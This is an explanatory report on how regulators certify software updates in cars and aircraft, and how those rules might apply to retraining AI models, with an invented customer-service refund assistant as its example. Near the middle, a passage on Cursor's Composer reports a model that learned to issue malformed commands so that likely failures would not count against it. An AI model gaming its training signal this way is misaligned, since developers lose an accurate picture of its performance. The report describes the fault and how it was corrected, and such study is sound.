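# Certification of software changes in vehicles and aircraft as a precedent for approving AI updates

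## How vehicles and aircraft are approved, and why a software change reopens the question

Certification establishes, before a car or aircraft goes into use, that its design meets the safety rules. A government authority decides this for aircraft, and in Europe and many other places for cars too. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles.

Either way, the finding is about a particular design, and for a long time a car's design did not change once the car had left the factory. Manufacturers can now change how a car steers or brakes years after selling it by updating its software wirelessly. Someone then has to decide whether the original finding still holds for the changed car.

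Developers of AI models have much the same problem. They replace and retrain models that people already use, and a model can go on learning from its users after release. Vehicle and aviation authorities have rules on who checks a change, how they check it, and who may release it, so they are a natural place to look for a precedent. How well the precedent fits AI depends a good deal on what the authorities approve.

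### Cars: type approval and self-certification

Type approval is an authority's finding that a vehicle design meets the rules, and it covers every vehicle built to that design. Its international basis is the 1958 Agreement, a treaty under which countries adopt common technical rules (the UN Regulations) for steering, brakes, lights and so on.

The treaty's revised text sets out the procedure (United Nations, 2016). A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a single country with a detailed description of the type. A technical service, meaning a laboratory or inspection body working for the authority, runs or supervises the tests. The authority picks the variant likely to do worst, so the service does not need to test every one. If the type passes, the authority approves it, and the manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it sells is identical to the approved product. Other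 countries that apply the same Regulation must accept the approval without testing again.

The promise that each vehicle is identical to the approved one is where software causes trouble. After an update, cars already on the road differ from the design that the authority tested. The treaty does have a procedure for changed designs. The manufacturer must report any change in the recorded particulars without delay, and the authority then chooses what to do:

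- It issues revised pages (a "revision") if the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect on safety or the environment and the type still complies.
- It grants an "extension" of the approval if, for example, the change calls for further tests.
- It can require a new approval where it thinks one necessary.

Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, describes an owner who wants a software update that affects compliance with UN Regulation 79, which covers steering. The update changes no mechanical parts, but the car needs a new approval certificate. The certificate number stays 00322, while its extension changes from 00 to 01. The software's RXSWIN (an identifier for the software that matters to one type approval) changes from 0023 to 0024.

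Vehicle approval still fits software updates awkwardly, because updates mean that a vehicle has to comply at several points in its life, not only when it goes on sale. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an action plan on this problem from a UN workshop in November 2025. The plan's remedies include a new numbering system for approval extensions.

The United States does not require type approval for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, states in its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) that it issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards and must by law use "reasonable care" in doing so. If a vehicle does not comply or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a remedy. Penalties can reach $27,168 per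 violation. No authority therefore has to approve a car's new software in advance, and any official check comes afterwards. The 1958 Agreement allows for this approach, as the carmakers' association OICA pointed out in *The 58 Agreement* (2015), but the United States has not joined it.

### Aircraft: type certificates and DO-178C

For aircraft, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate, the aviation counterpart of type approval, for each design of aircraft, engine or propeller. Under section 21.41 of the US aviation regulations, the certificate includes the design, its operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations against which the FAA recorded compliance, and any other conditions. The FAA therefore finds a design safe only within stated limits of use. A separate set of rules, *Changes to Type Certificates*, governs later changes to the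 design.

The FAA judges software as part of the aircraft, engine or piece of equipment that contains it, rather than giving it its own type certificate. It usually applies DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in December 2011 (the European edition, ED-12C, is equivalent). The standard has three layers: objectives, activities and evidence. Objectives state what must be true, for instance that the finished program meets its requirements. Activities are ways of achieving the objectives, such as writing tests from those requirements and running them. Evidence is what the developer can show afterwards, such as test procedures, results and records of who reviewed what. Much of this evidence concerns how people built and checked the software.

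How much of this a developer must do depends on the software level, a grade from A to E based on the worst failure the software could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which in practice means losing the aircraft. Level B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E software has no effect on safety, and the objectives do not apply to it. The engineers who assess the safety of the whole system assign the level, so the programmers cannot choose a lower one to reduce their work. Lower levels also require less paperwork. At level D, for example, the source code does not count as part of the official design data.

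The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), accepts DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the regulations. The standard is not law, so a company may propose another method. A company that relies on the circular must follow it in all applicable respects. When that company modifies approved software, it must carry out a change impact analysis to identify what the change affects and what must be verified again.

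### Approving the product or approving the process

An authority overseeing a series of changes can examine the changed product each time, or it can audit the manufacturer's process for making changes and then let the manufacturer make them on its own for a while. Examining the product gives the authority direct evidence about what people will use, but it has to be repeated for every change. A process audit covers any number of changes, but the authority then relies on the manufacturer's judgment about each one.

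Real schemes assess both product and process. Type approval has always included some process checks. The authority must be satisfied with the manufacturer's production controls before granting an approval, and it reviews them at least once every three years. But those controls are meant to keep the product the same. Aviation also gives some credit for process. The FAA lets a company keep using its older DO-178B methods for new software if, among other conditions, it has already used them on a certified product at a software level at least as high, though the product still needs its approval.

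*UN Regulation No. 156*, on software updates, goes further by having authorities audit a process meant to change the product. A carmaker must first obtain a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), its process for preparing, checking and delivering updates. It must show the authority, among other things, that it can identify every software version, find out which other systems an update interacts with, and record whether the update affects anything that has type approval. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check the process at any time and withdraw the certificate if the process no longer meets the requirements.

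Once it has the SUMS certificate, the carmaker can apply for approval of the vehicle type. The authority or its technical service then tests a car to check that it has the measures described in the documents. For instance, if an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must be able to go back to the previous software or put itself into a safe state. These type approvals remain valid even if the SUMS certificate later expires.

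The SUMS certificate covers the carmaker's process, and the type approval under Regulation 156 covers the car's ability to take updates safely. (Zastrow explains "vehicle type" here as all of a manufacturer's vehicles that use the same technical solution for updating.) Neither is an approval of any particular update. If new software changes the steering in a way that matters to Regulation 79, the steering approval must still be extended. The authority lets the carmaker determine which updates affect an approved characteristic, using a process that the authority has audited.

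Regulation 155, on cyber security, has the same two parts. The official text on EUR-Lex requires an application to include a certificate for the carmaker's cyber security management system (CSMS), which is its process for handling attacks. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes both Regulations as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Its assessors read the documents and interview people at the manufacturer.

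Countries have already argued over the split between certifying the process and approving the product. According to the log at GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in March 2026 in which one authority had issued the management-system certificate and another had granted the type approval, which made both assessment and enforcement harder. Germany wanted the same authority to do both. The UK objected that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, that the change would cause problems for carmakers who use several authorities, and that ordinary quality certificates such as ISO 9001 don't have to come from the authority that grants type approval. By May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a joint proposal on the requirements for approval authorities. The underlying problem is that when the two tasks are split, the authority that approved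 the car may never have met the people who will change it.

### When and where the two Regulations apply

Regulation 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021, the date given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). That only made approvals available. The European Union then made them compulsory in stages, and the Vehicle Certification Agency lists these dates for ordinary mass-produced vehicles:

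| From | Regulation 155 (cyber security) | Regulation 156 (software updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | New whole-vehicle type approvals | New whole-vehicle type approvals, if the condition below holds |
| 7 July 2024 | Existing type approvals | New whole-vehicle type approvals, with no condition |
| 7 July 2026 | | New complete vehicles, if the condition below holds |
| 7 July 2029 | | New completed vehicles (those that a second firm finishes, such as a chassis that gets its body elsewhere) |

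The condition is that the manufacturer issues updates that affect type-approved characteristics after a vehicle is registered. A carmaker that never issued such updates could wait to comply. Small production series have later dates.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* page lists 61 contracting parties, including Albania, Armenia and Australia, which accept approvals under the Regulation. Outside the EU, these countries need not require every carmaker to get an approval, because the 1958 Agreement lets them keep their own rules alongside the Regulation. The Gulf states' standards body adopted the text as a Gulf standard in January 2024. The United Nations announced a first series of amendments in *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). They deal with the provisions on RXSWIN and, since 4 June 2026, have bound the countries that apply the Regulation.

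### What changes when the software is a trained model

All of these rules were developed for software that people write. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. An engineer can usually explain what a line of braking code is for, but a single weight generally has no purpose of its own to explain.

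Training all the weights of a large model is expensive, so developers often train an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the main model while the main model stays fixed. A frozen model's weights do not change between releases, however much it is used. In learning in service, the developer changes a deployed model's behaviour by training it on data from its use.

In an invented example, a company runs a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. The main model is frozen, but every week the company retrains an adapter on top of it, with 20 million weights, on 5,000 corrections from users. The assistant is learning in service, but in weekly batches, so there is at least a definite new version each week that somebody could examine.

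No vehicle or aviation rule applies to this assistant, although the vocabulary fits it surprisingly well. Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instruction, and a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, so a new adapter would count as an update. The software levels fit less well. They measure danger to an aircraft, so a program that wrongly pays out refunds would be level E, with no objectives to meet. A scale for this assistant would still grade software by its worst failure, but it would have to measure financial loss and harm to customers.

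Approving each weekly adapter as a product would require 52 examinations a year, each finished within the week. A three-year certificate for the retraining process would instead cover about 156 new versions. But a SUMS certificate lets a carmaker release updates without new approval only if they leave the approved characteristics unchanged, and the carmaker has to be able to tell which updates do. Retraining can change any of the adapter's 20 million weights. A batch of corrections about delivery times might also change when the assistant grants a refund, and that wouldn't be obvious from the weights.

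Treated the way a car or an aircraft would be, one weekly update of the assistant goes through these steps:

1. Decide whether the assistant may learn in service at all.
2. Identify exactly which version is running now and which will replace it.
3. Analyse what the change affects, directly and indirectly.
4. Test again whatever the change may have disturbed.
5. Classify the change, which settles who has to approve it.
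6. Limit how far later updates may go without a fresh approval.
7. Protect the update channel and the training data from attack.
8. Release the new version, watch it in use, and withdraw it if it misbehaves.

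## Deciding whether a system may learn in service at all

Before anyone can check an update, the developer has to decide what kind of updates there will be. There are three main options:

- With frozen releases, the model stays the same until the developer builds a new one, as with ordinary software.
- With checked retraining, the developer regularly trains the model on data from its use, tests the result, and only then releases it.
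- With unchecked learning, the weights change while people use the model, and nobody tests one version before the next replaces it.

The refund assistant falls under checked retraining as long as the company tests each week's adapter. If the company stops testing, the weekly updates become unchecked learning.

### What speaks for each option

Learning in service is attractive mainly because it can fix faults quickly. Suppose the assistant develops a fault that makes it pay 20 wrong refunds a day. If the company releases a new frozen model every 13 weeks, a fault that appears at a random time will last six and a half weeks on average, or about 910 wrong refunds. With weekly retraining, the average falls to three and a half days, or 70 wrong refunds, plus any delay for testing. Unchecked learning could cut the delay to minutes, provided the model learns the right behavior from users' corrections.

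Learning can also fit a model to local conditions. A car could adapt to the roads its owner uses, and an assistant to one shop's customers. But if 100,000 cars each learn separately, there are soon 100,000 different versions, and testing one car reveals little about the rest. Type approval doesn't work in that case, because it depends on the cars being identical. GlobalAutoRegs logs a discussion from before May 2021 in which one of the UN's vehicle experts listed continuous learning in individual vehicles, rather than across the whole fleet, among the issues regulators still had to address.

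Frozen releases have their biggest advantage in testing, because a test result applies to the version that the developer tested. This advantage is largest for rare, serious failures. According to ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report on automated vehicles, human drivers in the United States have about one fatality per 74 million miles. If a new version of driving software had exactly that fatality rate, the chance of seeing no deaths in N miles would be e^(−N/74 million), which falls to 5% at about 222 million miles. So a fleet that covers 10 million miles a week would have to run the same software for about 22 weeks without a death before its operator could be 95% confident that the software is no deadlier than human drivers. If the software changes every week, the count restarts each time, unless someone can show that the old evidence still applies. Simulations and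 test tracks are much quicker, but they also test one particular version.

Giving every user the same version makes all this testing practical, but it also means that a faulty update can affect every user at once, whereas one human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to other drivers overnight. ITF, drawing on work by Koopman and Widen, warns that a software update could cause a cluster of crashes that statistics treating crashes as independent events would not predict.

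### Where the authorities stand

Vehicle and aviation bodies have addressed learning in service in documents with very different levels of authority. The main text for cars is *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from WP.29, the forum at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that writes the vehicle Regulations. The International Transport Forum (ITF) is an intergovernmental think tank with 69 member countries, so its report is advice.

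The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set out its plans in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper for developers in March 2024, then proposed formal specifications (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025. It explained the proposal to a trade magazine in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, and presented the draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

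| Source | Standing | Unchecked learning | Checked retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNECE (cars) | Guidance | Not allowed if it significantly modifies a certified function | Allowed, with renewed certification for significant changes |
| ITF (cars) | Policy advice | No ban, but more explainability for "self-learning" tools | No ban |
| FAA (aircraft) | Agency plan | Research topic that may need new regulations | Allowed, with safety assurance for each version |
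| EASA, concept paper (aviation) | Guidance | Out of scope | In scope if the model is frozen at approval |
| Halldale, on EASA's proposal (aviation) | Proposed specifications | Banned for now | Allowed through controlled, documented changes |
| SAE International and EUROCAE (aviation) | Draft standard | Out of scope | In scope for supervised offline training |

### Cars: renewed certification for significant changes

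WP.29 recommends that AI software updates "shall not significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. It also wants developers to validate and assess AI systems before deployment. A carmaker can therefore retrain a model on data from the road, test it, and go back to the authority if the change is significant.

A car that learns in small steps by itself would still need a kind of check, even though the word "significantly" might seem to leave room for such learning. If a lane-keeping model learned to correct its course slightly more gently, someone would have to measure the change to know that it was small, and keep measuring, because many small steps can add up to a large one.

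The document does not bind anyone in the way that a UN Regulation does. It began as a draft resolution and became a "guidance document" in early 2024, a title meant to reflect how mature it was. That March, Canada and the European Commission saw value in the text but no need for WP.29 to endorse it yet, since it would keep changing with the technology. The carmakers' association OICA wanted an endorsement, as a first foundation. WP.29 adopted the text in June 2024 under the still more modest title of "considerations".

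FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring organisations, had proposed that self-learning functions should not be allowed in operation at all. When UN experts discussed FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the representative of OICA, the carmakers' association, agreed with FIA about online learning. He backed the position that a new version of AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment if it matters to a type approval. The representative of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, added that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. Only the US representative questioned whether AI needed regulating.

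The carmakers had a practical reason to accept this. CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and carmakers, argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that the existing UN Regulations still worked for machine learning as vehicles then used it. That position is easy to defend while the industry freezes its models before shipping them, but it would be much harder to defend if cars kept learning on the road.

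A carmaker may retrain a steering model and submit it for approval, but authorities in the UN system have no common method for judging whether the retraining went well. The British transport ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) pointed out that several UN Regulations, including Regulation 79 on steering, require a functional safety assessment. However, the UN had no framework for assessing AI as part of a safety-critical system. UNECE's *AI*, a later proposal for a working group, said that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features. In June 2025 UN experts were still discussing whether to set up a dedicated AI group.

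ITF comes closest to accepting learning in service under certain conditions. It wants public authorities to guarantee sufficient explainability, meaning that people can understand what led the system to a result, "even more so when self-learning AI tools are used". But "self-learning" sometimes only means that a model trained without human-labelled examples, so the phrase is weak evidence that ITF would accept cars that change their own driving after sale.

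### Aircraft: learned AI and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes most clearly between "learned AI", which is static while the aircraft operates, and "learning AI", which continues to change. The agency cares about this difference because it determines whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control.

A designer can still improve learned AI by recording data in service, training the model further on the ground and deploying an updated version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for this. They require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards. The FAA doesn't expect the existing software guidance to be adequate, because engineers can't trace a model's weights back to requirements as they do with code.

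The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. It suggests two places for that assurance, the operating environment and the learning process. For the refund assistant, the first could be a $50 limit on refunds, written in ordinary code that no retraining can alter. For the second, the training program might rerun a set of test conversations after every adjustment and discard any adjustment that fails. Although engineers have experimented with adaptive flight controls for decades, the FAA considers learning systems a research topic. It thinks learning systems may need new regulations, for instance on active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

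EASA's concept paper excludes online learning, where the model keeps learning in service. It covers offline learning, where the model is "frozen" at the time of approval. Even among frozen models, EASA will initially accept those trained on labelled examples only if no part of the machine-learning component is at level A or B, the two most critical, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

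The 2025 proposal, at least as EASA described it to Halldale, comes closest of the documents here to an outright ban. EASA said that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments", but added that this was the position "at this stage". Developers would train models offline and release updates through controlled, documented changes, and the models would be monitored in service for new risks. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, which provides for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, so the aviation rules would be stricter than the Act on this point.

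EASA's proposal is not yet a rule. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comment had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA also has to write a second proposal that applies the general framework to each aviation domain. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that this was expected during 2026.

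In the meantime, EASA (2026) has released a new draft of its concept paper, which is open for comment until 12 August. The announced additions include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Online learning is not among them, and neither of these additions requires it. A developer can train a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then freeze it and submit it for approval. A system could also run without a pilot while its weights stay fixed.

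The standards bodies made the same choice as EASA did in its concept paper. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 covers only "non-adaptive" models, trained offline on labelled examples, up to level C. The committee says this "limits risk by preventing online learning". It also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. That approach seems hard to apply to a model that changes during a flight.

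The standard is late. Its first ballot received about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

Leaving something out of a standard's scope does not make it illegal, but for any commercial project the effect is probably much like a ban. As with DO-178C, a company could propose another method. But an applicant whose system learns in service would have to invent the whole method and persuade the authority that it works, while specialists are still unsure about the easier case of systems that do not learn in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository,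 describes continuing uncertainty over how to certify airborne machine learning with confidence.

### How AI products already learn after release

Makers of ordinary AI products don't need an aviation authority's approval, and some retrain their models very quickly. The best-documented example is Cursor, a programming tool whose Tab feature suggests the user's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company released a model, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and trained the next version on the results. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step took only one and a half to two hours.

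In Cursor's example of the training reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

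Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes a retraining cycle of about five hours, with automated tests before each release. This is checked retraining, at a faster pace than any certification authority has had to handle.

The same account gives an example of how such learning goes wrong. Composer issues commands, for instance to read a file, and Cursor's engineers had been discarding training examples in which a command was malformed. Discarded examples could not count against the model, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, issuing a malformed command became the better option, and training produced more of them. The engineers fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures. The fault came from the way the company scored its users' data, and a check of only the finished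 model could easily have missed the cause.

Recommendation systems can update even faster. *Monolith* (2022), a paper by engineers at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, describes one that sends part of its newly trained weights to the live service about every minute. No person can examine a version that lasts a minute, so this is unchecked learning in practice, even if the company has alarms running.

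These companies can work this way largely because their systems' mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from Tab, and a viewer can scroll past a dull video, so the user acts as a last check on every output. A driver, however, has no time to review what the braking software is about to do. The refund assistant is somewhere in between, because a wrong refund costs money and the customer who receives it has little reason to complain.

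### Does freezing make a system less safe?

A frozen model keeps every fault it had at release, while the world it was trained on changes. If the retailer behind the refund assistant switches to a slower delivery firm, a frozen assistant will keep treating late parcels as lost. Cars encounter new road layouts and new kinds of vehicle. On this view, a rule against learning in service protects people from faults that learning might introduce, but leaves them with faults that are already known.

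The FAA acknowledges that a model may perform worse when conditions move outside the range its developer considered. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage "data drift", a change in the data a system receives. But neither agency concludes that the model should adapt by itself. The FAA would handle such changes through its existing programme for the safety of aircraft in service, as it does for conventional systems. Data from use would show what has gone wrong and how urgent it is, and the designer would release a corrected version with its own safety assurance.

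Whether that reply is good enough depends on how long the check takes and how often an update breaks something. If testing the corrected adapter takes two days, the assistant that pays 20 wrong refunds a day will pay 40 more during the delay. If one untested update in ten introduces a fault that causes 200 wrong refunds a day, and the company takes three days to notice, releasing updates untested causes an average of 60 wrong refunds per update (a tenth of 600). Testing is then worth the delay if it catches more than two thirds of the new faults. If only one update in twenty introduces such a fault, the average falls to 30, and even a perfect test would prevent fewer wrong refunds than the delay would cause.

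So the argument against freezing can hold for a cheap, low-stakes product. It gets weaker as the worst possible failure gets more serious, because a single bad update to steering software could outweigh years of small improvements. It also leaves out that the developer can nearly always stop using the faulty part. The company could send every claim about a late parcel to a human until the new adapter is ready, and a carmaker can disable a driver-assistance feature. This takes away something useful for a while, but nobody has to trust an untested model.

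The organisations around a frozen model can still learn. ITF recommends formal protocols, modelled on aviation, so that everyone involved in automated vehicles learns from each safety incident and acts on it. Aviation became very safe this way, with software that did not change in flight.

The remaining part of the objection, that checks are slow, is fair. If a correction takes a year to approve, people spend that year exposed to a known fault. The FAA recognises that the need for assurance limits how often a designer can update a model, and it wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for each revision. It also wants to gain experience with AI in lower-risk uses before moving to critical ones.

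By that standard, the refund assistant is a reasonable candidate for weekly retraining. The company should test every adapter before release and keep the refund limit in ordinary code. It should also give all customers the same adapter, even if separate ones would suit some of them better, because 5,000 corrections a week might be enough for one decent set of tests but not for hundreds.

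## Recording exactly which version is running

The refund assistant's weekly tests are of little use unless the company can show that it tested the same adapter that is now running on its servers. If the servers load last week's adapter by mistake, the test report doesn't apply to the version customers are using. Car and aircraft authorities face the same problem, so they tie each approval to a baseline, which is the recorded, approved version that engineers use as a reference when they describe and test every later change.

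### Aircraft: part numbers and the configuration index

Aircraft software has a part number, like a pump or a bracket. Mechanics can load much of it without removing the equipment from the aircraft, which makes it fairly easy to install the wrong version, or only part of the right one. In its circular on DO-178C, the FAA asks for a way to verify the part number of such "field-loadable" software after loading. It also asks for protection against corruption and partial loading, with the required strength depending on the software level. Another safeguard must prevent anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function during flight.

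A common way to detect a bad load is a checksum, a number computed from all the data in a file. The equipment computes it again from the data that arrived and compares the result with the number supplied. If the connection dropped after 90% of the file had arrived, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. With a 32-bit checksum, random damage goes unnoticed about once in 4.3 billion cases (2³²).

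Under DO-178C, the developer records what a part number refers to in a document called the software configuration index. This lists the finished program, every piece of source code, any older software that the developer reused, and the related requirements and test records. It also gives instructions for building and loading the program. A companion index lists the compilers and other tools. Another engineer should be able to rebuild an identical program from the archive years later.

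DO-178C also covers "parameter data items", which are files that affect how a program behaves without changing its executable code, such as a table of limits for one model of engine. Developers have to identify these files separately. The standard therefore covers changes to a system that leave its code the same, which is important for AI.

### Cars: one number for the software behind one approval

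In the UN system, a short number called an RXSWIN represents the list. Each RXSWIN belongs to one Regulation, so a car can have an R79SWIN for steering and an R152SWIN for automatic emergency braking. Under Regulation 156, the R79SWIN represents the software that contributes to the steering characteristics covered by the approval. That could include software in several control units, such as the steering unit and the camera that finds the lane markings, but not the software in the radio.

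The carmaker defines the number. *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, by the testing company UL Solutions, gives the example of "RX79" followed by the carmaker's own number for its steering software. The carmaker must keep an auditable register of all the software the number covers, before and after each update. The register lists each version and its "integrity validation data", such as a checksum or a hash. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, longer than a checksum, that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.

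UL Solutions advises a unique RXSWIN for each software version, but Regulation 156 requires a new number only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval. The carmaker decides whether it does in a separate step. The table adds invented version numbers and an invented repair to the steering example from Zastrow's slides.

| Event | Steering unit | Camera unit | R79SWIN | Steering approval |
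|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car goes on sale | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0023 | 00322, extension 00 |
| Repair to the fault log, with no effect on steering | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0023 | 00322, extension 00 |
| New lane-keeping behaviour | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0024 | 00322, extension 01 |

After the repair, 0023 refers to a different set of files than it did on the day of sale, and only the register shows the difference.

An inspector can read the number through the diagnostic socket that garages use to look up fault codes. In the procedure Zastrow describes, the carmaker tells the authorities that it may install 0024 on registered cars, and they can then check a car's software at its periodic inspection. The inspector sees only the number, so a car that displayed 0024 while running the wrong steering software would pass. To catch that, someone has to compare the installed software with the register, and Regulation 156 requires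 the carmaker to have a process for doing so.

Some cars do not store the RXSWIN. The inspector must then be able to read the software versions directly, and the carmaker must declare to the authority which approvals those versions belong to. The carmaker must update the declaration every time a version changes.

### The 2026 dispute over the identifier

The original Regulation 156 did not require carmakers to use RXSWINs. An April 2024 proposal logged at GlobalAutoRegs would have made them compulsory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028. In November 2025 the countries that apply the Regulation adopted the 01 series of amendments, which requires the identifiers where they apply. GlobalAutoRegs records 42 votes in favour and none against, but the countries have been arguing about the details since then.

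One argument is over how many identifiers a car needs. According to an interpretation GlobalAutoRegs lists among the papers for a June 2026 meeting, a carmaker that updates registered cars must assign an identifier, or RXSWIN, for every approval it assesses during the update process. It can leave out systems whose software it doesn't plan to update. France has pressed the UN's working parties to write matching provisions into each relevant Regulation, using a template from UN resolution R.E.3.

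OICA, the carmakers' association, doubted in February 2026 that this would add anything. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it warned of a circular reference, in which Regulation 156 would rely on the steering rules to define the identifier while the steering rules relied on Regulation 156. The drafting complaint is fair, but giving each regulation a separate role can remove the circularity. Regulation 156 can govern how the carmaker keeps the register, while Regulation 79, on steering, requires the number on the steering approval, where an inspector would look for it. Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems, already works this way. In the EUR-Lex text, its approval form has one line for the R171SWIN and another for how to read it.

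Proposal GRVA/2026/27, named after the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA), would extend this to steering, braking and other systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) lists 13 Regulations that it would amend. One of them was Regulation 155, on cyber security, but the task force preparing the text removed it in June, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). An R155SWIN would have been awkward because so much of a car's software affects its cyber security.

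GRVA/2026/27 would also let a carmaker obtain one approval for the software of cars already on the road and another for the software of new ones. Suppose the carmaker fits new cars with a better camera from 2027 and rewrites the lane-keeping software to suit it. Cars from 2024 still have the old camera, so a repair to their software has to build on the old version. Separate approvals would let the carmaker develop the two versions independently. Regulation 171 already permits this, and says the authority and carmaker should avoid repeating tests where possible.

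The drawback is that one model of car may end up with several approvals. The Netherlands raised this concern on 3 September, along with another about when production counts as discontinued. Under GRVA/2026/27, as under Regulation 171, production would not count as definitely over while the carmaker still intended to seek approvals for updates. The authority's file on a driver-assistance system must be kept for at least ten years after production ends, so a carmaker that keeps updating its old cars delays the start of that period.

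The industry's requests in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* were narrower than the doubts it raised in February. OICA and CLEPA, the suppliers' association, wanted the wording to match the R.E.3 template and to apply to older versions of the Regulations too. They also wanted to remove a requirement that systems under Regulations 157 (automated lane keeping) and 171 comply with the 01 or a later series of Regulation 156. At present, a carmaker can satisfy Regulation 171 by complying with the original version of Regulation 156.

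The task force accepted some of these points in September and sent others back for rewording. GRVA then discussed the proposal but did not adopt it. It asked for the latest amendments as an official document at its next session, so the changes to the steering Regulation are still pending. In April, the task force had settled on "option 2" for applying the identifiers, and by September the UK was submitting options 7 and 8.

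Japan has concentrated on cars that don't store the RXSWIN. In September it proposed to drop the repeated declarations of software versions and have carmakers declare how the versions correspond to RXSWINs. Its draft of 20 November, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, keeps the repeated declarations and adds a link between the versions on the car and the RXSWIN. The November draft seems better, because an inspector who reads "steering 5.0, camera 2.1" needs a way to find out that these versions correspond to RXSWIN 0024, and an out-of-date declaration could make an approved car look unapproved.

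Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval would have access to the carmaker's register. Without access, an inspector in one country could read 0024 from a car approved in another and be unable to look up what it covers. The broader question of numbering is also far from settled. The task force's draft mandate, which runs to November 2029, includes possible changes to approval numbers and a classification of updates.

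### A configuration record for the refund assistant

The refund assistant needs both a short release number and a register behind it. The register is harder to define than a car's because the assistant's behavior depends on more than the model. Before each conversation, the model receives a system prompt, a page of standing instructions. It can call tools, ordinary programs that look up an order or pay a refund. It also searches a retrieval store of company documents, such as the returns policy, and reads a memory of notes about the customer from earlier conversations.

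| Item | What the company should record | Can it change behaviour while every weight stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Hash of the weights, serving software and its settings | Yes, through the serving software and settings |
| Adapter | Hash and a stored copy | No |
| Training data snapshot | The week's 5,000 corrections, with a hash of each | No, it acts through the next adapter |
| Training code and settings | Code version, order of the examples, size of each adjustment, random seed | No, they act through the next adapter |
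| System prompt | Full text | Yes |
| Tools | Version of each program and the description that the model reads | Yes |
| Retrieval store | Version of every document and of the search software | Yes |
| Per-user memory | The notes in use during each conversation | Yes |

Say the company tests release 31 on Monday and puts it into service. On Wednesday someone in another department changes the returns policy from 30 days to 60, and the assistant starts refunding purchases that are 45 days old. Nobody has retrained the model, so a record that covered only the weights would still show release 31, and Monday's tests would seem to apply to Wednesday's refunds.

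A change to a tool can cause subtler problems. If the order-lookup program starts returning the purchase date instead of the dispatch date, every parcel will look later than it is, even though the model has not changed.

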